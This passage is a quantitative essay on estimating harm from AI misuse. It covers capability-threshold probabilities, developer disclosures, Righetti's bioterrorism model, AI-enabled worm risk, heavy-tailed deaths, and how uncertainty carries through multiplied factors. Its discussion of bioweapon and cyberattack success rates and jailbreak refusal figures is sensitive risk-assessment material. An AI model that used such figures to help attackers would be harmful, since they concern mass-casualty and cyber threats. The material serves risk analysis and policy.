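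Wisakanto and colleagues use broad probability bands, each covering a factor of ten, because nobody has the records to support a precise probability for an unprecedented event. Such bands suit probabilities of one in a thousand or one in a million. They are less suited to the probability that a model has crossed a capability threshold, because a band from 10% to 100% would group a model at 12% with one at 95%.

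The closest published figure to a probability that a threshold has been crossed concerns a different danger, AI that speeds up AI research. One of Anthropic's thresholds is crossed when AI doubles the pace of the company's own AI progress. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic estimated when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 that progress was running at 1.88 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The company recorded the threshold as not crossed, although 32 of its 100 fits of the trend gave a figure of 2 or more.

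On these figures alone, the probability that progress had doubled was about a third. The repeated fits capture only statistical error, not uncertainty about whether the index of benchmark scores measures progress properly or how much of the acceleration AI caused. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated the threshold as crossed because it could not rule out a doubling. A day after the release, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold after all. The rule covers acceleration that the company observes or expects, and Anthropic based its decision on the models it expected to build next.

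### Where the prior comes from

The 30% prior for Model C needs justification because the prior has a large effect on the final probability. With the same negative test result, a prior of 10% would give a final probability of about 2%, and a prior of 50% would give about 17%. To choose a prior, an assessor can ask experts, consult forecasts or extrapolate from earlier models.

Experts can judge things that no automated test covers, such as whether a plan would work in a real laboratory. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had specialists rate the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 matches a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. With such small panels, one person's opinion can change the result a lot. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence, found that Anthropic's verdict on the upper biological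 threshold depends mostly on weaknesses people noticed in sessions like these.

Surveys of a developer's own staff are weaker evidence still. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of one in its February 2026 risk report because of the small sample, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Later that year, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores were growing at only 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The gap shows that an assessor could go badly wrong by treating individual productivity as a measure of company-wide progress.

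An assessor can also count evidence twice. If the experts have already seen Model C's test results, their probability reflects those results. Using it as a prior and then applying Bayes' rule to the same test will move the estimate too far. The assessor should either ask the experts for their probability before the test, or take the one they give after seeing the results as final.

Forecasters can avoid that problem by stating their views before testing begins, but their forecasts can be wrong. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz gives the example of the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below the doubling that METR found at Anthropic. One miss is weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasters in general. A more basic difficulty is that a forecast needs an outcome somebody can check.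 For a dangerous capability, that outcome is often the developer's own announcement, so forecasters are partly predicting how cautious the developer will be.

Estimates based on trends in benchmark scores rely less on opinion, but the period used to calculate the trend can determine the result. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete in about half of attempts. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons* (2026), calculates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since. Suppose last year's best model had a time horizon of four hours and a dangerous task takes a skilled person 24 hours. The slower trend gives this year's model a time horizon of 12 hours, which is too short for the task, while the faster trend gives it 40 hours, which is long enough.

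The model's predecessor is often the most useful starting point. Anthropic argues that it should treat Mythos 5.1 as crossing the lower biological threshold because the model is generally more capable than earlier ones it had treated that way. The argument is sound if biological ability rises with general ability, which may not happen with every new model. Biologists who had tried both models rated Mythos 5.1 as no more helpful than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and sometimes less helpful.

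To set a prior for Model C, an assessor could start with the probability for its predecessor, raise it in line with the benchmark trend, and have experts adjust it for what the benchmarks leave out. None of these sources is good enough to justify a single prior, so it makes sense to publish the final probability under low, central and high priors.

### How developers word uncertain results

Developers do not publish such probabilities. They have mostly dealt with ambiguous results by acting as if the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI said in 2025 that it lacked "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met its High biological threshold, but treated the model as High anyway. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 extra protections because, according to a summary of the model's *System card*, the company could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help. This provisional step has since become routine.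 In July 2026 Anthropic wrote of Claude Opus 5 that "we treat the model as having" the lower biological capability.

Adopting safeguards when a developer cannot rule out a capability is sensible, since a modest chance of a catastrophe can justify them. But "cannot rule out" is much less helpful to someone who needs a number, because it is compatible with a probability of 5% or 95%. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached its Critical cyber threshold, the highest in its framework. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company tightened security and paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet the new standard. After 25 days and more testing, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. In August, outsiders could not tell whether the company thought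 this was likely or merely possible.

The wording can vary even within a document. In its summary of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model has the lower biological capability. In the detailed section, it says that it is difficult to tell with full confidence whether any model does, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having it. A reader could take the first statement to mean a 95% probability that the model has the capability, and the second to mean 60%.

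Anthropic has continued to judge that its models fall short of the upper biological threshold, but with less confidence. In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and still restricted access to the model's advanced biology capabilities, as it had for Mythos 5. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. Mowshowitz agreed but asked what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. An assessor who reads only the verdicts will see no change between June and November. Looking only at the safeguards could lead an assessor to think the model has crossed the threshold.

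What a company publishes can also differ from what it believes. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the same report added that it was plausible the company did exceed that factor. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed this early-warning threshold. Readers cannot fully check the basis for METR's view. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

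Companies have some reason to leave the probability vague. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's evaluation of Mythos Preview, the company's policy since February 2026 puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on the overall level of risk. Anthropic also says that once it has safeguards in place for a capability, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has it. This is understandable because testers' time is limited, but it leaves the probability unmeasured in the cases where the company thinks the danger might be real, and an outside assessor has to guess it.

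### Where the capability is nearly certain

There is little uncertainty about whether models have crossed some cybersecurity thresholds. OpenAI based its conclusion about Astra on expert-led tests as well as benchmark scores. In those tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Anterola and colleagues had already noted that AI agents had found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws in open-source software. One is a good approximation of the probability that Astra has crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold. This estimate applies only to OpenAI's definition, as Anthropic defines its top cyber tier differently and judged in November that Mythos 5.2 had not reached it.

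In biology, the probability depends more on the threshold. The latest models have a high probability of meaningfully helping people with a basic technical background, though nobody has shown that it is as close to one as in the cyber case. A numerical threshold like Model C's is harder to settle, because a model can help some students without helping ten in a hundred. The probability that a model can replace rare experts in developing novel weapons, the upper threshold, is still unsettled, so a careful estimate of the first factor is most useful there.

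When the probability is already near one, refining it changes expected harm little, since raising it from 95% to 100% adds only about 5%. Safeguards can have a much larger effect. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the help attackers get is proportional to the share of requests the model doesn't refuse, the drop in that share from 41% to 8.5% would cut that help nearly fivefold. Attackers can try again after a refusal, so the real reduction is probably smaller, and estimating it requires evidence about the attackers as well as the model.

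## Estimating attempts, success and harm if it does

If Model C does have the capability, the harm it adds depends on how many people try to misuse it and how well they do. With the frequency of attempts split into actors and attempts per actor, a harm model for misuse has four parts:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success per attempt × damage per success

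Suppose 1,000 criminal groups each make two attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victims $1 million. Expected harm is then $100 million a year. An AI model can raise any of these four numbers, and because they are multiplied together, modest increases compound. A model that raised each by 20% would roughly double the harm, to $207 million. An assessor who measured only the effect on the success rate would estimate an increase of $20 million instead of $107 million.

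### Steps that must all succeed

Most attempts consist of several steps, and the attacker has to complete every one, so the conditional probabilities of the steps multiply, as in the three-factor formula. Even a small error rate at each step greatly reduces the chance of completing a long procedure. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the non-profit research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) considers a laboratory procedure with 14 hard steps. Someone who fails each step 3% of the time, about the rate of medical error in surgery, completes the procedure 65% of the time. At a failure rate of 11% per step, that falls to about 20%.

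It is easy to forget that the probability of passing each step should be conditional on having passed the earlier ones. Suppose a tenth of would-be attackers are experts, who pass each of three steps 80% of the time, and the rest are novices, who pass each step 5% of the time. On average, 12.5% of attackers pass the first step. An assessor who uses 12.5% for all three steps would estimate that 0.2% of attackers complete them. The true figure is 5.1%, about 26 times as high, because most people who pass the first step are experts and will probably pass the other two.

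Righetti warned reviewers about this error. People who manage to make a virus are probably unusually capable and determined, so they are more likely than the average person to obtain materials and avoid the police. Estimating how much more likely requires judgement.

### Alternative routes

Sometimes an attacker needs only one of several routes to work, and fails only if all of them fail. For independent routes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

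P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

Anterola and colleagues use this formula for the first stage of a cyberattack, where an attacker may either trick an employee or exploit a software flaw. Suppose there are four ways into a network, with success rates of 30%, 20%, 10% and 5%. All four fail 48% of the time, so the attacker gets in 52% of the time. An assessor who treats getting in as a single step and considers only the most obvious route will put the chance at 30%. If the attack has two further steps with probabilities of 50% and 40%, the estimate for the whole attack will be 6% instead of 10.4%.

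The same mistake makes defences look better than they are. Closing the 30% route still leaves the attacker a 32% chance of getting in through the other three, but a model that includes only the 30% route would put that chance at zero.

The formula can also overstate the risk because it assumes that the attacker tries every route and that the routes fail independently. An attacker with time for only one route has at most a 30% chance. If an alert security team tends to stop all four routes, the combined probability is between 30% and 52%.

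Repeated attempts follow the same rule, so the result depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti assumes, based on past terrorist plots and a survey of forecasters, that about half of attackers give up with each doubling of the time required. Of those who spend a month trying, 32% would reach three months and 8% would reach a year.

Most people therefore give up before they have much chance of succeeding. The median forecaster in the survey gave a STEM graduate a 0.8% chance of making a virus after three months' work and a 7% chance after a year. On these figures, about 63% of successes would come from the few who keep going for at least a year. Righetti infers that an AI model would have a large effect on the total only if it sped up novices enough for them to succeed within three to six months.

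### A bioterrorism estimate, input by input

Righetti's report covers attacks by a "lone wolf", which it defines as one person or a group of up to five not acting for a state or terrorist organisation. It counts only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people. In the main scenario, AI has the effect on STEM graduates that Model C's threshold describes and also helps them produce a satisfactory plan for an attack.

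The model has six inputs. It starts with the number of people with a given level of education and enough money for equipment. It multiplies this by the share who could make the virus in a laboratory, the share of those who would get past practical obstacles such as the police, and the share who would try in a given year. The last two inputs are the probability that a release starts an epidemic and the number of deaths if it does.

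The evidence for these inputs varies in quality. Righetti counts people using American degree statistics, adjusts for age and wealth, and scales the result up to the world. The estimates of laboratory success rely more on opinion. Twelve experts in an earlier study gave highly skilled people a 55–75% chance of success and novices a 0–5% chance. The survey's medians implied about 11% for biologists with laboratory PhDs and 1% for STEM graduates. Righetti uses 20% and 1%.

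Historical cases provide evidence about practical obstacles. One database records 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 succeeded. Among individuals seeking biological agents, the success rate was lower, at 10 out of 48. The probability that a release starts an epidemic is based mostly on private conversations with experts. Righetti breaks it into three conditional steps with probabilities of 40%, 50% and 80%, which multiply to 16%, and rounds the result to 20%.

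The table shows Righetti's inputs for each group. Where AI changes an input, the second figure is the value with AI. The two bottom rows are the products of the rows above them.

| | Biologists with laboratory PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get past practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
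| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected attacks per year without AI | 0.0060 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |
| Expected attacks per year with AI | 0.0121 | 0.0343 | 0.0104 |

The groups together make an expected 0.008 attacks a year without AI and 0.057 with it. If 20% of attacks start an epidemic, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from about 0.16% to 1.1%. Righetti's own figures, which come from simulations that vary the inputs, are 0.15% and 1.05%. Without AI, the PhD biologists account for about three quarters of the risk, although they are by far the smallest group. With AI, the STEM graduates account for 60%.

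Only about a third of the increase follows directly from the capability in Model C's threshold. If the share of STEM graduates who are capable rises from 1% to 11% and nothing else changes, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises to 0.47%. The rest of the increase depends on assuming that the same AI would make many people in the other groups capable too, and that people without PhDs would be twice as likely to try once success seemed easier. Both assumptions are plausible, but a trial with STEM students would not measure either.

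The figure for practical obstacles is also unsettled. Righetti argues in the text for raising it to 50% for novices who have already succeeded in the laboratory, but the summary gives 33% and the main tables give 26%. At 50%, the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI would be about 2%.

### Checking the headline figures

On GovAI's summary page for the report, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, with about 10,000 expected deaths a year and $120 billion in damage. The full report has different figures. For each set of figures, dividing the added deaths by the added probability gives the implied number of deaths per epidemic.

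| Source | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Added deaths per year | Implied deaths per epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI's summary page | 0.1% | 0.6% | 10,000 | 2.0 million |
| Righetti's estimate in the full report | 0.15% | 1.05% | 12,000 | 1.3 million |
| Reviewers' medians in the full report | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6,000 | 1.2 million |

The reviewers were six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Their agreement with Righetti is weaker support than it seems, because they had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and numbers. Even so, the experts estimated that 350,000 people could engineer a virus with AI's help, about a third of Righetti's 981,000.

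The full report uses an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, which matches none of the implied numbers. With that average, an extra 0.9 percentage points would add 22,500 deaths a year instead of 12,000. The gap arises mainly because Righetti's figures for deaths, 2,000 a year without AI and 14,000 with it, are medians of simulated results. Expected harm is a mean, which is higher than the median when a few results are very large.

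Righetti's 90% range with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. If the simulated results are roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve, a range this wide implies a mean about four times the median of 14,000, or nearly 60,000 deaths a year. A regulator who compared the median with a limit on expected deaths would therefore probably be using a number much too low for Righetti's own assumptions.

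### Asking forecasters for the result

Another method is to ask people to estimate the probability of the outcome and let them decide how to account for the steps leading to it. Williams, Righetti and colleagues recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong track records for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2025. According to the institute's memo on the study, the participants estimated the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again, assuming that language models had certain capabilities or that governments and developers had put certain safeguards in place.

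In the study, the median expert initially put the risk at 0.3% a year. This rose to 1.5% if language models had several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. The increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, since the question covers only epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people. With both mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and safeguards on the models, the experts' forecasts fell back close to the original level, according to the forum post *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*.

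This method doesn't require anyone to list every route to an epidemic, so a missing route does not automatically count as zero. But it does little to explain why two people disagree. The study also isn't an independent check on the bioterrorism report, because Righetti worked on both and used the survey to choose several of the report's inputs. The experts' starting figure is twice Righetti's 0.15%, although their question set a higher minimum number of deaths. Righetti suggests that their figure is higher partly because they also counted laboratory accidents.

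The forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would advance. They expected the hypothetical capabilities no earlier than 2030, but according to the forum post, further research with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio indicated that models already had some of them. Their higher figure therefore became relevant years before they expected, though this error does not show that they misjudged terrorism.

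A randomised trial later gave the forecasters some experimental evidence. Active Site, a research organisation, ran it in mid-2025 to test how access to language models affects people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that superforecasters predicted the results better than experts in virology and biosecurity did. After seeing the results, most participants in the forecasting study slightly lowered the probability they gave to a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

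They also predicted that if a future trial found that language models made people five times as successful, the likelihood of an outbreak would double. The link between skill and risk is stronger in Righetti's model, where STEM graduates' success rises elevenfold and risk rises sevenfold. Part of the difference may be that the forecasters' question was wider and included accidents in professional laboratories, which depend little on how skilled novices are.

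One-off surveys go out of date as models improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a dashboard described in September 2026, uses a group of AI models to make new forecasts of biological and cyber risk every week. These forecasts can keep up with news about AI, but like the surveys, they have few past attacks to draw on.

### Computer worms

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by John Halstead and Luca Righetti (2026), applies a similar approach to a cyber risk. A worm is a malicious program that spreads by itself between computers. Halstead and Righetti consider worms that destroy or lock up data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. They divide the risk into what attackers can do, whether they are willing to do it, and the damage that results.

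They conclude that the main obstacle is a rare kind of exploit, a working attack on a software flaw, that is powerful enough to let a worm spread without anyone's help. Their scenario is that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop such exploits. They asked a small group of cybersecurity experts and strong forecasters how the risk would change if this capability were widely available:

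| | Change in the median estimate |
|---|---|
| Probability of at least one worm attack in 2026 causing $10 billion or more in damage | roughly tripled |
| Total expected damage per year from worms | two- to fivefold rise, to tens of billions of dollars |

Halstead and Righetti conclude from the survey and their own model that the added damage would plausibly be billions of dollars a year. The survey suggests a figure towards the upper end of that range. If the total after the rise were $20 billion, a doubling would have added $10 billion and a fivefold rise $16 billion.

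GovAI ran the survey in 2025, before the release of Claude Mythos, so the answers reflect an older view of what AI could do in cybersecurity. But the survey asked how much damage attackers would do if they had a capability, so a model acquiring that capability does not make the estimates wrong. They could become outdated if other conditions change, such as how quickly companies repair flaws. The respondents disagreed about which restrictions on release would best reduce the risk.

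Attackers' willingness limits the damage in the cyber model, as it does in the biological one. Ransomware gangs want payment, and a worm that destroys data at random brings in little money, so an AI model that enabled thousands of criminals to write one might add few attacks. But a worm can spread much further than its author intended, so $10 billion in damage does not require many people who want to cause that much.

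### When a few events dominate the average

The harm from epidemics and worms is *heavy-tailed*, which means that very large events are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Righetti gave reviewers an example in which an epidemic has a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. The expected number of deaths is:

0.5 × 10,000 + 0.4 × 100,000 + 0.1 × 10,000,000 = 1,045,000

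The largest outcome accounts for 96% of this total. (Righetti's sheet gives a total of 1.4 million and attributes two thirds of it to the largest outcome, but these figures do not follow from the three numbers.) An assessor who counted only the more likely outcomes would get 45,000 deaths. An assessor can also give extreme outcomes too much weight. Righetti got an average of 2.7 million from a distribution that allowed outcomes well above 10 million, and 1.7 million after cutting it off at 10 million.

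Past events are a poor guide to an average of this kind. Suppose one epidemic in 1,000 is very large, and these very large epidemics cause half of all epidemic deaths. A record of 100 epidemics has about a 90% chance of containing none of them, in which case its average will be about half the true one. If the record contains one, its average will be several times too high.

Researchers often describe such events with a *Pareto distribution*, in which the chance of exceeding a given size falls as a power of that size. For epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people:

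P(deaths > x) = (10,000 / x)^α

A smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, and sample averages converge very slowly. If α is 1 or less, the mean is also infinite, because larger and larger events contribute at least as much to it as smaller ones.

An epidemic can't kill more people than the world's population, so the true average is finite. But if the tail is heavy enough, the estimated average depends mainly on the largest event the assessor allows. The next table uses α = 0.5 and cuts the distribution off at different sizes.

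| Largest epidemic allowed | Median deaths | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 38,000 | 316,000 |
| 100 million | 39,000 | 1 million |
| 1 billion | 40,000 | 3.2 million |
| 8 billion | 40,000 | 8.9 million |

The typical epidemic is almost the same size in every row, but the average varies by a factor of 28. Real data follow a milder version of this pattern. Righetti compares several sources on the size of epidemics, including a study by Marani and colleagues (2021) of epidemics since 1600, and finds that most imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers that range to 0.4 million to 1.1 million.

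The survey participants thought human-caused epidemics above 100 million deaths were much less likely than the historical data suggest. That may be right, since designing such a virus could be very hard, but it means that much of the average depends on opinions about events nobody has seen. AI could also change how likely the deadliest epidemics are. In a second scenario, where AI also helps attackers identify more dangerous viruses, Righetti raises the average epidemic from 2.5 million deaths to 10 million. The yearly figure then rises from 14,000 deaths to 52,000, although the chance of an epidemic increases only from 1.05% to 1.3%.

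An assessor can deal with this by stating the largest event included in the estimate, explaining that choice, and showing how much of the expected harm comes from each range of event sizes. Giving the probability that deaths exceed each of a few fixed numbers also helps, because these probabilities exist and stay stable even when the average does not.

### Converting deaths to money

Righetti converts deaths to dollars using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $87.50 to reduce their risk this year by one in 100,000, together they would pay $8.75 million to prevent one expected death, without anyone putting a price on a particular person's life.

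Righetti takes the $8.75 million per death from US government guidance, adjusted for inflation. Multiplying this by 12,000 added deaths gives $105 billion, which the report rounds to $100 billion. GovAI's summary page gives $120 billion for 10,000 deaths, or $12 million per death. Economic damage does not explain the difference, because Righetti estimates it at only about $570,000 per death in an epidemic.

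The choice of value per death matters more than that discrepancy. An epidemic would kill people worldwide, but an American figure reflects what Americans can afford to pay. Other methods that Righetti lists give values of $3 million, $1.5 million and $1.3 million. At the lowest of these, the same 12,000 deaths come to about $16 billion, nearly seven times less.

Adding economic losses raises a similar problem. A loss of $100 hurts a poor farmer in Kenya much more than a banker in New York, and epidemics often do more damage to poorer economies. Righetti mentions weighting losses by income but leaves it out of the main result. An assessor who needs a dollar figure can avoid most of these disputes by also reporting deaths separately, as Righetti does.

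### Whether anyone can estimate intentions

The input with the least evidence is the share of people who would try to cause an epidemic. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* asks whether a typical American mass shooter, who has no particular expertise or resources, would choose a biological weapon over a gun if he could. Past cases provide little evidence on this question. Most terrorists do not want to kill as many people as possible, no terrorist has successfully used a contagious pathogen, and an epidemic would also threaten the attacker's own side.

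Righetti starts from a database of 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 in which people pursued biological agents other than toxins. If half of these people had STEM degrees, and about 21 million people in the world had the relevant education and money, each of those 21 million had roughly a one in 100 million chance of trying in a given year. Not everyone who tried would have wanted an epidemic. The researcher Rose Hadshar reviewed past cases and estimated that about two STEM graduates might have pursued an epidemic virus had it been feasible.

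Two cases are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Even if both were certain and the underlying rate never changed, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.24 to 7.2 cases over the same period, a factor of 30. The rate also changes over time, as when jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. Public records also miss plots. They show about eight incidents with the poison ricin in the United States this century, while some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intended such an attack.

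Righetti's figures show how hard the estimate is. The main model assumes that 0.03 per million STEM graduates, or one in 33 million, would try in a given year. The best guess in the report's appendix for the average person is one in a billion, 30 times lower. The appendix and main text also differ on how often Americans plot to assassinate the president. The appendix puts the rate at about one in 400 million adults a year, based on 32 known plots since the Second World War. The main text treats the same 32 plots as 32 per 400 million.

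In the main model, the STEM graduates add about 0.66 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. With the appendix's rate and the same doubling because of AI, they add 0.02 percentage points.

Righetti accepts much of the objection, calling this input especially difficult and expecting future research to narrow it less than the others. Righetti also suggests that governments may have better information in private. But Righetti argues that people who decide about AI models have to assume something about attackers' intentions anyway, and that writing the number down lets others see it and replace it, which they can do with an online calculator Righetti provides. Righetti also compares several kinds of violence to find limits for the rate, assuming, for instance, that attempts to cause an epidemic are at least ten times rarer than mass shootings.

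This is a good reason to publish the number, but it doesn't make the estimate of expected deaths reliable. The comparison between risk with and without AI is somewhat more reliable. If the true rates are a tenth of Righetti's in every group, the risk is ten times lower both with and without AI, and the sevenfold increase stays the same. A regulator that sets its limit in deaths per year still needs the absolute figure.

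An assessor can also work out how common the intention to attack would have to be for the capability to matter. In Righetti's model, the ten-point rise adds about 520,000 STEM graduates who could carry out an attack. If 20% of attacks start an epidemic and an epidemic kills 2 million people, the rise adds 1,000 expected deaths a year when each of these graduates has about a one in 200 million chance of trying in a given year. The estimate from the 13 recorded cases is above that rate, and the appendix's best guess is below it. People who cannot agree on a rate may still agree on whether it is likely to exceed one in 200 million.

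### Inputs for Model C

For Model C, the assessor uses the rounded figures from GovAI's summary page. These figures cover slightly more than Model C's specification, because Righetti's scenario also includes help with planning and help for PhD biologists and other people. The share of attackers who still get useful help despite Model C's safeguards is invented.

| Input, if Model C has the capability | Value |
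|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic without generative AI | 0.1% |
| Yearly chance with Model C and no safeguards | 0.6% |
| Average deaths per epidemic | 2 million |
| Added deaths per year without safeguards | 10,000 |
| Share of attackers who get useful help despite the safeguards | 20% |
| Added deaths per year with safeguards | 2,000 |

The last row assumes that the added risk is proportional to the share of attackers who get help. If the most capable attackers are also the best at getting around safeguards, the true figure is higher. If Model C's developer released its weights, anyone could remove the safeguards, and the assessor would have to use the 10,000 figure.

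## Multiplying the factors and carrying the uncertainty through

The expected harm from Model C is the product of three numbers. The model has the capability with a probability of 8.3%, which earlier sections round to 8%. If it does, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises by 0.5 percentage points, and an epidemic kills 2 million people on average:

0.083 × 0.005 × 2,000,000 = 830 added deaths a year

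The calculations below use the figure of 830, which leaves out the safeguards. If only 20% of attackers get useful help despite them, the figure falls to about 170, and the deaths shown for Model C would also fall to a fifth.

### One average, two cases

The 830 deaths are an average over two cases. If Model C has the capability, it adds about 10,000 expected deaths a year, and if it lacks the capability, it adds none. Even the 10,000 is an average, because in any one year the extra epidemic either happens or doesn't:

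| What happens in a year | Probability | Added deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Model C lacks the capability | 91.7% | 0 |
| It has the capability, but no extra epidemic occurs | 8.26% | 0 |
| It has the capability, and an extra epidemic occurs | 0.04% | 2 million on average |

The chance of an extra epidemic within the year is about one in 2,400. If Model C has the capability, an extra epidemic results about every 200 years, and if not, none ever does. The one-in-2,400 chance therefore does not mean one epidemic every 2,400 years, since Model C has the capability either in every year or in none.

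Suppose Model D certainly has the capability, but only vetted users can reach it, so it raises the yearly chance of an epidemic by just 0.04 percentage points. Its expected harm is about 830 deaths a year, the same as Model C's. A better test could move Model C's figure close to zero or close to 10,000, but it wouldn't change Model D's. Readers can't tell the two models apart from the product alone, so it makes sense to also publish the probability of the capability and the expected yearly deaths if the model has it.

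The zero in the first row is also an assumption, because a model that falls short of the threshold may still help some attackers. The earlier distribution, which counts every level of ability, put expected harm at 25% of the harm from a ten-point rise. On that basis, Model C adds an expected 2,500 deaths a year, three times the two-case figure.

### Why best guesses do not multiply

Each input is also uncertain. Suppose a calculation has three factors, and the assessor is 90% sure that the true value of each lies between a tenth of the best guess and ten times the best guess. The best guesses are medians, so the true value is as likely to be above them as below. Multiplying them gives the median of the result, but expected harm is a mean, which in this case is about 19 times the median.

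Errors in the two directions have unequal effects. If the true value is ten times the best guess, the error adds nine times the guess. If the true value is a tenth of the guess, the error takes away only nine tenths of it. For a lognormal factor, the size of the gap depends on σ, the standard deviation of the factor's natural logarithm:

σ = ln 10 / 1.645 ≈ 1.40

mean / median = exp(σ² / 2) ≈ 2.66

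With three independent factors, the ratio is 2.66³, or about 19. An assessor can avoid this error by multiplying means instead of medians, because the mean of a product of independent factors equals the product of their means.

If the factors depend on one another, multiplying means also gives the wrong answer. When every pair of logarithms has a correlation of ρ, the formula for three factors becomes:

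mean / product of medians = exp((3 + 6ρ) × σ² / 2)

At a correlation of 0.5, the mean is about 360 times the product of the best guesses. High values of the factors now tend to occur together, so the largest products occur more often.

| Correlation between each pair of logarithms | 90% range of the product, either way | Mean, relative to the product of best guesses |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 17 times | 4 |
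| 0 | 54 times | 19 |
| 0.25 | 130 times | 82 |
| 0.5 | 280 times | 360 |
| 1 | 1,000 times | 6,800 |

The product of the best guesses is the same in every row. The correction matters much less when the ranges are narrow. If the assessor knows each factor to within a factor of two, the mean is only 1.3 times the product of the best guesses when the factors are uncorrelated, and 1.7 times when their correlation is 0.5.

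The mean is the right number for expected harm, though many experts will think it looks wrong because it is so far above the median. They are right that the true value is probably lower. The chance that it exceeds the mean is only 11% if the factors are independent and 4% if they have a correlation of 0.5. The mean is this high because of a small chance of something very bad, and it is not the most likely outcome.

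Two of Model C's three inputs are already means. The 8.3% is the assessor's overall probability, which includes doubts about the test, and the 2 million is an average. The half-point rise matches the median answers of Righetti's reviewers, so it is better to treat it as a median. If the true value could be ten times higher or lower, the mean is about 1.3 points, and expected deaths increase from 830 to about 2,200.

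A lognormal distribution suits numbers that have no upper limit, but a success rate cannot exceed 100%. For a success rate with a best guess of 8% and a tenfold range, the distribution puts a 4% chance on values above 100%. Counting those values as 100% lowers the mean from 21% to 18%.

Multiplying best guesses can give a result that is too low or, when the probabilities are close to one, too high. The simulated experts in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimated the probability of success at each of nine steps in a ransomware attack by criminals using AI. Multiplying the most likely values gives about 11%. When the researchers simulated the whole attack, the most likely success rate was 1.6%, with a 90% range from 0.4% to 15%, so 11% is near the top of the range. For one step, for example, the most likely value was 61%, but the range ran from 10% to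 92%, which left much more room below than above.

### Shared causes and double counting

Factors often depend on each other because they share a cause. A skilled attacker does better at every step, which is why treating the steps as independent gave an answer 26 times too low in the earlier example with experts and novices. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a higher chance of success would probably also attract more attackers, and that their calculation leaves this out. The assessor can also be a common cause, because someone who overrates AI will probably overestimate the number of attackers, their success rate and the damage.

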